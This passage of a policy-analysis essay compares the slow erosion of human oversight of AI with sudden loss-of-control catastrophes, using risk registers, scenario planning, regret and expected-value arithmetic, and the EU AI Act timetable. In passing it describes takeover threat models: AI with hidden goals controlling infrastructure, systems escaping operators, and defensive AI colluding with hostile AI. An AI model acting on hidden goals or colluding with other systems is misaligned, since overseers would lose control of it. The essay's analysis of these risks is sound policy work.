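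The welfare ministry has a further reason to treat its own calculation separately. Twenty case reviewers in one department would have a negligible effect on any worldwide risk of disempowerment, but they would prevent wrong decisions about claimants from their first week. If careful sampling led the ministry to find and correct a fault behind half of its 100 daily errors, that would spare about 12,500 people a year, assuming 250 working days. This benefit would count for nothing in a calculation that included only permanent catastrophes, but a minister answerable to those claimants could hardly ignore it.

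### When one risk contributes to the other

So far the example has treated the two risks as separate, except that a catastrophe can cut the erosion short. But weak oversight could also make a catastrophe more likely, for instance if nobody reads the logs that would show an AI system breaking its limits. Ord's *The Precipice* calls such a condition a risk factor. An interview with him in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes risk factors as things that would not themselves bring about humanity's demise but could make people much more susceptible to threats that might.

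Suppose weak oversight causes one of the five percentage points of sudden risk. That point adds one unit of expected loss. An analyst can count that loss under erosion, which causes it, or under the sudden catastrophe, where the harm would occur.

| Where the shared point goes | Erosion | Sudden catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the event | 5.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Under the cause | 6.3 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
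| Under both, by mistake | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The calculation must be wrong, because it has the world losing 11.3 units when only 10.3 are at stake. Either of the correct methods is acceptable for describing the risks, but one gives a near-tie and the other puts erosion clearly ahead. Anyone who publishes such a ranking should therefore state which method they used.

Spending decisions do not require settling the question of labels. The analyst calculates the total expected loss with and without the grant, then takes the difference. A programme that fully restored oversight would reduce the expected loss by 6.3 units, because it would remove both the erosion and the percentage point of sudden risk that weak oversight causes. A programme that eliminated the sudden risk by other means would reduce it by 4.7 units. Doing both would reduce it by 10.3 units rather than 11.0, because both programmes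 remove that same percentage point.

This method credits each post with the risks it reduces. An evaluator inside an AI company would get credit for reducing both risks, while case reviewers in a benefits office would probably get no credit for the shared point. An analyst who credited all spending on "accountability" with a fifth of the sudden risk would be giving credit to posts that probably don't reduce that risk.

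80,000 Hours recommends including such spillovers in a problem's importance where possible, but they are hard to separate in practice. In its 2025 update, it says that AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, might not be a big additional problem if people adequately addressed the other issues on its list. The same could be true of gradual disempowerment. The value of working on it would then depend on how much people working on the other issues achieved.

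### Spending now or later

How much good money does also depends on when someone spends it. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) describes one reason to wait and four to start early.

Ord calls the reason to wait nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong danger or take the wrong approach. Someone else may also do the same work later with better tools. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done when he was writing would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

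Early effort is better when it changes the direction of a field, because a correction does more good the sooner it comes. Training and better organisation also bring benefits for longer if they come first. Early recruiting helps a movement grow, and Ord suggests that an hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast can damage the movement. Starting early also helps with work that has serial depth, where each stage must wait for the one before, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord is least certain about this last reason, since the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

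In 2014 he concluded that people worried about AI should mostly build capacity for a decade and leave much of the specific research for later. That advice depended on a survey whose median respondent gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which made most of the risk seem 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and some forecasters now expect AI to take over software engineering in 2028. On that timeline, the same reasoning favours direct work. Threats are easier to see when they are closer, recruits have less time to contribute more work than it took to recruit them, and there may not be enough time left for work that must be done in sequence. Amodei's view that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones is a good example of nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly, and of how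 it fades as models improve.

Ord's original advice applies better to a funder who still expects superintelligence around 2050. Even then, he allows for some early research, because it can show whether a risk is credible and attract academics to the field.

Nearsightedness is less of a problem with erosion, because part of the erosion is already visible in case files. Delay loses a moderate share of the benefit. In the invented example, a measure that cut the yearly hazard from 0.30% to 0.27% would save 0.50 units over 50 years if it began today and 0.40 if it began ten years from now. With a one-time risk, the same delay could lose almost none of the benefit or all of it, because a safeguard may do as much good as it ever could if it is ready a month before the dangerous transition, but does none if it arrives a month after.

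The one oversight task the ministry cannot postpone is measuring how well its reviewers work now. If it waits until 2032, it will be unable to find out how many planted errors they would have caught in 2026. In Ord's terms this is course setting, because the measurements would show whether the ministry needed the larger programme at all.

### Discounting later losses

Discounting means giving less weight to a loss the later it occurs. At a yearly rate d, a loss that comes after t years counts for 1/(1 + d)^t of its full size.

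The discount rate matters here because the erosion in the example is spread over half a century. Suppose any sudden catastrophe would come after five years. With no discounting, erosion leads by 5.3 to 5.0. At 1% a year the sudden catastrophe leads by 4.8 to 4.2, and at 3% by 4.3 to 2.8. Many governments use rates of around 3% to evaluate projects such as roads and dams, so an official who followed standard practice would have chosen the sudden risk without noticing that the discount rate determined the result.

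Whether that is right depends on the reason for discounting. Money that people don't need yet can earn a return, and losing $1,000 later matters less to people who expect to be richer by then. Those are good reasons to discount financial costs, such as refunds, but much weaker reasons to discount deaths or the loss of self-government. Todd gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a forest, where a child steps on it a hundred years later. Most people think the delay doesn't make the injury any less bad, but with a discount rate of 3% a year, the cut would count for about a nineteenth of a cut today.

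Another possible reason for discounting the later loss is that people may not be around to suffer it. The example already allows for that possibility by counting erosion only where the catastrophe does not happen, so adding a discount rate for the same reason would count that possibility twice.

Some philosophers defend giving less weight to the well-being of future people, and others hold that present duties, such as repairing past injustices, come first. A funder who accepts either view should apply it to both sides of the comparison. On the usual account, most of the badness of extinction also lies in the distant future, so strong discounting would shrink the 100 units as well as the 40.

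### Small probabilities of vast losses

People also disagree about the figure of 100 units, because it depends on whether future generations count. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse for people alive at the time, but vastly worse if the generations who would otherwise have lived also count. On that view, the loss from extinction might be millions of units rather than 100, and even a tiny reduction in its probability would outweigh anything a welfare ministry could do.

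In a famous calculation, Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which gives about 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) would then be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations overstate by many orders of magnitude the value of reducing risk.

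One of his objections uses the formula for repeated risks, with centuries in place of years. Bostrom's figure is for the risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%. A tiny reduction in the total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and most of those centuries are far beyond the influence of anyone alive now.

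His next objection concerns background risk, meaning the dangers that remain once one is gone. With a constant risk r per century, the expected number of further centuries is about (1 − r)/r, which is four at 20% and 99 at 1%. So if the world is as dangerous as many advocates say, preventing one catastrophe gains humanity only a few centuries on average, because something else will probably end it soon afterwards. Great danger then weakens the case for removing any single danger, though people normally argue the opposite. The correction from 5.0 to 4.7 units in the example is a mild case of this effect.

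Thorstad tests this on an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favourable model put the cost at $0.125 to $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a background risk of 20% per century and gets $50 to $200. If the spending reduces the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250 to $1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the correction can change which option saves more years of life for the same money. He adds that Bostrom's calculation ignores how populations change, although standard models give a significant chance that far fewer than a billion people will be alive.

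The main reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Under what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, perhaps because people will have learned to manage dangerous technology. This possibility matters even to someone who doubts it, because a 1% chance that humanity will last 10,000 centuries adds 100 centuries to the expected future, far more than the four that Thorstad's assumption allows. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a response to his paper, cites an estimate of 10^52 future lives, which would still be very large after many downward corrections.

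But this reply makes the conclusion depend on a small chance of a vast future, which many critics object to in the first place. If any probability above zero is enough, the cause with the largest describable loss will rank first. Thorstad lists philosophers who would resist this. Some think it reasonable to be averse to risk or to unknown probabilities, and others reject what they call fanaticism, the willingness to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. By contrast, 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, though it calls this an approximation.

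The case for working on sudden AI catastrophe doesn't depend on there being 10^52 future people, however. The example's 5% risk isn't minute, and the lives of the eight billion people alive today are enough to make it important. 80,000 Hours thinks AI risks would plausibly remain among its top problems even if it ignored future generations, provided transformative AI could arrive as soon as 2030.

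The small probability is the chance that one particular grant prevents the catastrophe. If $10 million removes 0.5% of a 5% risk, it has a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing so. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the grant saves two million lives on average, at $5 each. Thorstad quotes a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell that malaria nets cost about $5,000 per life saved. The grant would match that by removing only one part in 200,000 of the risk.

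That is a low bar, which explains why the argument persuades so many people who have no special interest in the far future. But an effect that size is far too small for a funder to measure. No funder could distinguish a grant that removes one part in 2,000 of the risk from one that removes one part in 2 million, or from one that slightly increases the risk by helping a company build more capable systems. By this calculation, the first grant would be a hundred times better than malaria nets, the second ten times worse, and the third harmful.

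## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

Expected value is little help to a funder who cannot tell how much a grant reduces a risk. Governments face the same difficulty when they plan for disasters that have never happened. The United Kingdom is a useful case because it scores sudden risks but not slow ones, and has published scenarios for the future of AI without saying how likely each one is.

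### How the National Risk Register scores a disaster

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, ranging from floods to attacks on satellites. The government department responsible for each risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), panels of experts with independent chairs then review the department's work.

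Each risk gets a likelihood score and an impact score, both from 1 to 5. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the likelihood bands:

| Likelihood score | Chance that the event happens within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

Impact is rated from minor to catastrophic and covers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, making it one of the most serious risks in the register.

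The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. This makes the scores slightly harder to compare than they look. Suppose a flood and a cyberattack each have a 2% chance in any year. The flood has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the cyberattack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. It would be hard to decide which period to use for an AI system that escaped its operators' control, because the harm might be unintended but the danger could change as quickly as any malicious threat.

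The way the register combines the seven kinds of harm may matter more for slow risks. The most severe consequences drive the impact score. Suppose one risk scores 5 for economic damage and 1 for everything else, and another scores 3 for all seven. If only the highest score counts, the first risk ranks higher, 5 to 3. If the department averaged the scores, the second would rank higher, 3 to 1.6. A general weakening of oversight would probably resemble the second, with moderate damage in many areas and no single severe loss.

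### How the Chronic Risks Analysis works

The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually damage the economy, security or people's way of life. In July 2025 the UK government published its first dedicated assessment of them, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, including climate change, antibiotic resistance and skills shortages.

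These risks have no likelihood scores. The government considers the usual probabilistic methods less effective for systemic and enduring problems, and it is mostly right. Antibiotic resistance is already here, so its chance of occurring in the next five years is 100%. Many other chronic risks would also get the top likelihood score, and planners could not use that score to judge how fast each one was growing or what else it would damage.

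Officials instead began with a review of the published evidence, which academics and other departments challenged. They then used workshops and existing government scenarios to describe how each risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. The map for AI connects it to cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and the power of large technology companies, among other risks.

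The analysis also includes an exercise for organisations. Participants choose several chronic risks, at random if they like, write short stories about how the risks might combine, and trace the consequences of one story from one year ahead to twenty or more. They then sort their possible responses by whether each reduces the harm, helps people cope with it, takes advantage of the change, continues existing work or closes something down.

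The welfare ministry could write a story that combines AI with skills shortages, in which software drafts more decisions each year while the ministry struggles to recruit reviewers. After three years the appeals tribunal has a long backlog, and after ten nobody on the staff can work out a claim by hand. The exercise would be a good way to discover this problem. But the ministry could not use it to decide whether to assign its twenty posts to reviewers or to emergency planners, because it does not compare the size of the two dangers.

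### Where AI and accountability appear

The government classes AI as a chronic risk. In the acute register, AI matters mainly because it makes other dangers worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks and lowering the skill they require. When departments update the register, they must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to the acute events they are responsible for.

The AI chapter of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, disinformation, criminal misuse, an international arms race, and job losses that could shrink the tax base. It warns that AI may outpace safety measures but does not discuss loss of control. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next edition of the acute register would include loss of control. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not commit to adding it, but noted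 that the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. The government's main public documents therefore treat AI as a slow risk, even though loss of control could be among the fastest of all disasters.

Accountability gets even less attention, and none of the 26 chronic risks is about its loss. The word appears in the chapter on dominant technology companies, where it refers to how those companies handle data. The chapter also covers a small part of the case for gradual disempowerment, the risk that a few companies could weaken the government's control by threatening to leave the country unless they got lower taxes and lighter regulation.

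Elsewhere, the Cabinet Office uses "accountability" for the rule that one named department leads the planning for each emergency. This sensible rule would settle who must act if the payment network failed, but it would not help a claimant challenge a wrongful debt.

The 2026 register comes closer to covering the erosion of accountability. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process and serious disruption to the criminal justice system. Either could damage the bodies that hold officials to account. But the register covers events, and the government added the justice entry because the system could come under sudden strain. The register would cover every court closing for a month, but probably not courts staying open after losing the expertise to question a department's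 software.

### The cost of separate lists

There are good reasons to keep the two lists apart. Emergency planners need to know what they would do on the day a disaster happens, and a chronic risk doesn't happen on a particular day. Scoring all 26 chronic risks would also involve a lot of guesswork, which readers might mistake for measurement.

But the separation leaves a minister with no official way to decide whether a chronic risk deserves more money than an acute one. The government uses the classified assessment behind the register to plan for the most severe risks, whereas each chronic risk comes with examples of possible measures and no ranking. The link between the lists only partly solves this, because weak oversight would be counted where it made a cyberattack worse, but not where it led to wrongful debts by itself.

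Some politicians think the choice of list matters. In April 2026 the Green MP Berry (2026) reported in *Calling for changes to the national risk register* that she and three other MPs had asked for the acute register to include risks from the country's lack of digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on. This lack of control is a slow problem, and the *Chronic Risks Analysis* already had a chapter on the dominance of foreign technology companies.

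An analyst could put the slow process on the same scale as a sudden catastrophe by defining it as an event with a date, such as "by 2031, fewer than 1% of the ministry's automated decisions receive a proper review, and the average appeal takes over two years". Forecasters can then estimate the event's probability, and a department can assess its impact. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, as is the line between a significant flood and a catastrophic one.

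The Delphi survey of AI experts used another method, which does not need a cut-off date for each harm. According to the research group MIT FutureTech, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk. This put slow and sudden harms on the same scale, and an expert could treat a slow harm as certain to happen while still being unsure how bad it would get. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changed. Five stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards, including weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

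Departments can score a risk even when its probability is disputed, because the register's bands are wide. The Delphi experts' estimate of about 17% for catastrophic harm from AI that pursues its own goals would score 4, the same as the pandemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 0.08% to 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 would score 1 or 2. Because the two surveys asked about different events, much of the disagreement would disappear once a department specified which event it meant and how much of the harm would fall on Britain.

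### From six uncertainties to five scenarios

The government takes a different approach to AI itself. Narayan (2026), a technology minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including the possibility of very rapid progress. It has not published a probability for that. Instead, the Government Office for Science gives policymakers a set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in which to test their plans.

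More than 70 experts helped create the original set in 2023. The team first chose five factors that were very important and very uncertain, then described two plausible extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team turned these into full stories.

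The June 2026 edition kept this general approach but rewrote the evidence and the stories. It also separated job losses from adoption, so there are now six factors:

- how capable AI becomes;
- who develops it and who has access to it;
- security, which includes whether AI stays under human control;
- how widely people adopt it and how much autonomy they allow it;
- how far it displaces workers;
- how well countries cooperate.

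Each of the six factors has a scale from 1 to 5. In the Slow Burn scenario, for example, capability, adoption and job displacement score 1 and security scores 4. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's. The scales allow 15,625 combinations, so the five scenarios are only a small sample.

By 2030, AI progress has slowed in two of the scenarios and continued in two more. In the last, Take-Off, it has accelerated so much that AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical infrastructure. Loss of control thus has its own scenario, as well as its own scale. The erosion of oversight has no scale and appears only indirectly, under adoption, most clearly in a scenario where companies remove people from most tasks.

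The Government Office for Science put the scenarios' likelihoods outside the project's scope. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where people do not even know the range of possible outcomes, and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The scenarios can also overlap, and the world could move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

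The claim about data is too strong. If AI had clearly accelerated by 2028, nobody would still consider Slow Burn as plausible as Take-Off. People also tend to supply their own probabilities when they are given none. An official who assumed that all five scenarios were equally likely would give accelerating progress a 20% chance, only because the team wrote one story about it and two about each alternative.

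### Choosing by regret

A decision-maker can use scenarios without probabilities by looking for the choice that would be least disappointing in hindsight. A choice's regret in a scenario is how much less it achieves than the best available choice would have. Suppose a government must divide a budget between sudden risks and oversight, and its advisers score the benefit of each choice under the three paths for AI progress. The scores used here are invented.

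| Benefit | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on sudden risks | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| All on oversight | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Even split | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Emergency controls achieve little if AI never becomes powerful enough to need them, and case reviewers achieve little if an AI system disables the whole payment network. Splitting the money evenly does better than the average result of spending it all on one or the other, because each has diminishing returns, so half the money produces most of the benefit that the full amount would.

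The best possible results are 7, 6 and 10. Subtracting each score from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

| Regret | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on sudden risks | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| All on oversight | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Even split | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The rule known as minimax regret picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the even split.

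This result does not depend on diminishing returns. Without them, the split would achieve the average of the two extremes, which is 4, 5 and 5.5. Its regrets would be 3, 1 and 4.5, and 4.5 is still the lowest maximum of the three options. Putting 60% of the money into sudden risks would reduce the largest regret to 3.6.

Each extreme does badly in a different scenario, so moving some money away from either one always reduces the worst disappointment. Without diminishing returns, splitting still helps whenever each extreme is better than the other in some scenario. The rule recommends some mixture in nearly every dispute of this kind, so its recommendation here is weak evidence that a mixture is right.

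### When probabilities change the choice

Someone who is willing to state probabilities can calculate the expected benefit instead. Three advisers with different forecasts would reach three different answers.

| Chance that progress slows, continues or takes off | All on sudden risks | All on oversight | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 70% | **7.9** | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 5.5 | 4.3 | **6.1** |
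| 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.8 | **6.1** | 5.5 |

The first adviser should spend everything on sudden risks. If they chose the split that minimises regret, they would give up 1.3 units of expected benefit for protection against a slowdown they consider unlikely.

The table also supports a better argument for the split than minimax regret. Suppose people agree that slower progress and continued progress are equally likely, but disagree about the chance of a take-off. The split has the highest expected benefit for anyone who puts that chance between about 14% and 50%, so two officials who put it at 20% and 45% could agree on the budget without agreeing on the forecast.

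This agreement depends on diminishing returns. Without them, the split never beats putting all the money into the better option, and spending everything on sudden risks is best once the chance of a take-off exceeds about 31%. The two officials would then disagree about which kind of risk should get all the money. Finding out how quickly extra spending loses its effect may therefore settle more arguments than another forecast of AI progress.

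### Objections to minimising regret

Minimax regret gives the same answer whether the chance of a take-off is 70% or 0.1%. That is defensible when people know nothing about the probabilities, which is rare. A government that always followed the rule would keep paying for protection against scenarios hardly anyone believed in, as long as the imagined losses were large enough.

The answer also depends on which scenarios are on the list, so whoever writes the list can decide the result, perhaps without noticing. If the advisers had left out the take-off, spending everything on oversight would have had no regret. If they had kept the take-off and added a case in which AI progress continues and accountability collapses for good, spending everything on oversight would achieve 20 in that case, spending everything on sudden risks would achieve nothing and the split would achieve 10. The largest regrets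 would then be 20 for sudden risks, 9 for oversight and 10 for the split, so oversight would be chosen.

Britain has experienced a failure of this kind. Before COVID-19, its reasonable worst-case scenario for a pandemic assumed influenza. The Cabinet Office reports that planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. The register also deliberately leaves out highly unlikely extremes. This is practical for floods, but people who worry about dangers such as human extinction do so because of the extreme case.

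The Government Office for Science acknowledges a similar gap in the AI scenarios, which generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. AI could become extremely capable while laws, costs or public distrust kept most organisations from using it. A failure inside an AI company could still happen, as the break-in at Hugging Face did before anyone had released the agents. But welfare offices would have changed very little, so the case for oversight spending would be weaker than in any scenario where capability and adoption rise together.

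Adding an option that the government would reject can also change which of the other options it should choose under the rule. Suppose that, in the original table, the government could also spend the whole budget on a system for shutting down data centres, which achieves 15 if AI takes off and nothing otherwise. The best result if AI takes off rises from 10 to 15, so the split's largest regret rises from 3 to 8. Spending everything on sudden risks still has a largest regret of 6, and the shutdown system has one of 7. Under the rule, the government should now spend everything on sudden risks instead of splitting the budget, although the results of both options are unchanged. Expected benefit does not have this flaw, because each option's score is independent of the others.

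### Scoring several criteria

So far the example has used a single number for everything a choice achieves. Multi-criteria scoring instead scores different kinds of benefit separately and combines them only at the last step. Analysts list the criteria, weight them, score each choice on each one, and add up the weighted scores. Here are some invented scores out of 10 for the welfare ministry's twenty posts.

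| Criterion | Case reviewers | Emergency planners |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people within five years | 8 | 2 |
| Prevents irreversible harm | 2 | 7 |
| Has evidence that it works | 7 | 3 |

With equal weights, the reviewers score 5.7 and the planners 4.0. If irreversible harm has a weight of 60% and the other two criteria have 20% each, the planners score 5.2 and the reviewers 4.2. The two choices tie when irreversible harm has half the weight, so the decision depends on whether a minister gives it more or less than that. No experiment on the reviewers or the planners could determine what weight the minister should choose.

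Splitting one criterion into two can also change the result. Suppose an official divides "helps people within five years" into "corrects wrong decisions" and "shortens appeals", and gives all four criteria equal weights. Benefits within five years now have half the total weight instead of a third. If the reviewers score 8 on both new criteria and the planners score 2, the reviewers' lead grows from 1.7 points to 2.8, though neither team would do anything differently.

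People also can't interpret a weight until they know what the scores stand for. A weight of 20% on preventing irreversible harm may be generous if a score of 10 means saving one office from losing its expertise, but it is far too low if a 10 means preventing human extinction. Analysts should therefore ask how much the step from the worst score to the best is worth on each criterion, rather than how important the criterion sounds.

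The method is still useful because it shows what people disagree about. A minister and a claimants' association might accept all six scores and differ only over the weights, in which case another month of research on the scores would be wasted. They should also agree on the weights before anyone fills in the table, because afterwards anyone can choose the weights that make their preferred option win.

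## Dividing resources and revising the division

A government can start spending before it has decided which risk is worse, because some measures reduce both. The harder arguments are about measures that reduce only one risk, or that reduce one and increase the other.

### Shared, separate and conflicting measures

| Measure | Effect on eroding accountability | Effect on sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|
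| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns that no single claimant can see | Warns other developers before a failure recurs |
| Independent audits | Give outsiders access to an office's records | Check whether a developer follows its safety rules |
| Tested ability to suspend a system | Keeps staff able to decide cases themselves | Lets operators stop a system without stopping the service |
| More case reviewers | Corrects wrong decisions | Little or none |
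| Better protection against theft of AI models | Little or none | Keeps dangerous systems out of hostile hands |
| Limits on who may use powerful models | May concentrate power in a few companies and officials | May slow the spread of dangerous abilities |

The first three measures help with both risks, the next two with one, and the last may set the two aims against each other.

To keep its ability to suspend a system, the welfare ministry could repeat the one-day test without its benefits software every three months, which would also give planners and reviewers regular practice. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025), an article in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*, recommends a human-controlled "kill-switch" and standards for backup systems and recovery. The backup matters as much as the switch because, if a single program pays every claimant, officials will hesitate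 to turn it off even when they suspect something is badly wrong.

People with opposite forecasts can agree on many of these measures. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to change society over decades. Yet the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", because both sides want transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation.

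Not every audit or incident report helps with both risks, however. An auditor who checks whether a model can help someone build a weapon learns nothing about wrongful debts. Publishing the details of an incident helps outsiders hold a company to account but may show attackers where its systems are weak.

### Resilience or restricted access

The sharpest conflict is over who should have access to powerful models. AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that keeping AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but would worsen ordinary risks by concentrating the market. They add that encouraging open-source AI would help society to cope with ordinary risks, but might release a superintelligence that nobody could control.

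The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough for governments to stop companies from selling some products. Its practical objection is that restriction depends on a single chokepoint. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons were enforceable, at great cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium. The paper argues that AI has no such bottleneck and that the models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. One cheaper training method could defeat the restriction, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared.

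Resilience relies instead on many defences, such as rewards for people who report software flaws, AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and power grids, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools, which anyone can download, have for years been far better than people at finding software flaws. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites in the early days of the internet, before defences improved.

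They also have a political objection. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. A government that used emergency powers to decide which models people may use would reduce the sudden risk by escaping some of the checks that protect against the slow erosion of accountability. Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every restriction. They think that voluntary testing before release, for example, could give defenders useful time to prepare.

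The main reply is that resilience depends on recovering from failures and learning from them, which is impossible if the first serious failure is permanent. AI Futures Project wants to prepare for a world in which people get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". It adds that using AI for defence fails if the defenders' systems are misaligned too, because the two sides' systems might make a deal. It also doubts that wide access makes a crisis easier to manage, since a government that wants to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

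To illustrate what the dispute depends on, suppose, with invented numbers, that recoverable AI incidents cause a country 10 units of damage a year. There is also a 1% chance each year of an event from which the country would never recover, a loss of 2,000 units, or 20 a year on average. A resilience programme that cuts the damage from recoverable incidents by 60% but does nothing about the permanent event would save 6 units a year. A restriction on access that halves the chance of the permanent event would save an average of 10 units a year for as long as it works.

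Over ten years, the resilience programme saves 60 units. The restriction has to hold for six years to save as much, and it saves only 5 units if freely available models catch up after six months. But if the permanent loss is 20,000 units instead of 2,000, the restriction matches ten years of resilience in a little over seven months. Two people can therefore both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions if one thinks restrictions soon stop working and the other thinks the loss would be enormous.

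Researchers can at least measure how long restrictions last, by tracking how soon freely available models match the best restricted ones. If the gap is only a few months, a government should use those months to build its defences, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects their view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because it would be dangerous for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up.

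The conflict is also smaller than it first appears. AI Futures Project would focus on large companies, which it expects to reach dangerous levels of capability first, or on treaties between countries. It does not want to ban open-source models while leaving those companies alone. Rules for the largest developers need not give them more power over everyone else, as long as someone can hold the regulator to account.

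### What the European Union postponed

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both the slow erosion of accountability and sudden catastrophes. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many that affect people's access to jobs, education and essential services. Software that decides who gets a benefit would normally count as high-risk. The requirements include keeping records and designing systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act also covers general-purpose models, and the code of practice for their developers addresses loss of control.

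In July 2026 the EU amended the timetable through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

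SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed only certain duties and left the Act's general start date unchanged. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The official reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards, specifications and guidelines before the duties began. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the wider aim was to simplify the Act while maintaining its level of protection.

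Critics see the change as a concession to industry. *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI, describes it as a retreat from the EU's habit of regulating first and says it gives technology companies breathing room. But BISI accepts that the standards and the bodies that certify compliance may not have been ready. Without standards, the duties might have produced a lot of paperwork and little oversight.

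The delay still does harm. If the duties would have prevented one in ten of the welfare ministry's 100 wrong decisions a day, postponing the duties for sixteen months, or about 333 working days, would allow roughly 3,300 more wrong decisions. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much better the duties will work once the standards exist, which nobody can yet observe.

The EU's timetable may reflect how much easier some duties are to supervise than others. A single office can supervise the few companies that build the largest models, whereas the high-risk duties apply to a huge variety of systems and depend on authorities in every member state. Officials did not say that loss of control matters more than unfair decisions, and the timetable alone does not show that they think so. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the same law also added bans on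 AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. People are suffering those harms now, so the amendment does not consistently put distant dangers first.

### Illinois and the single incident

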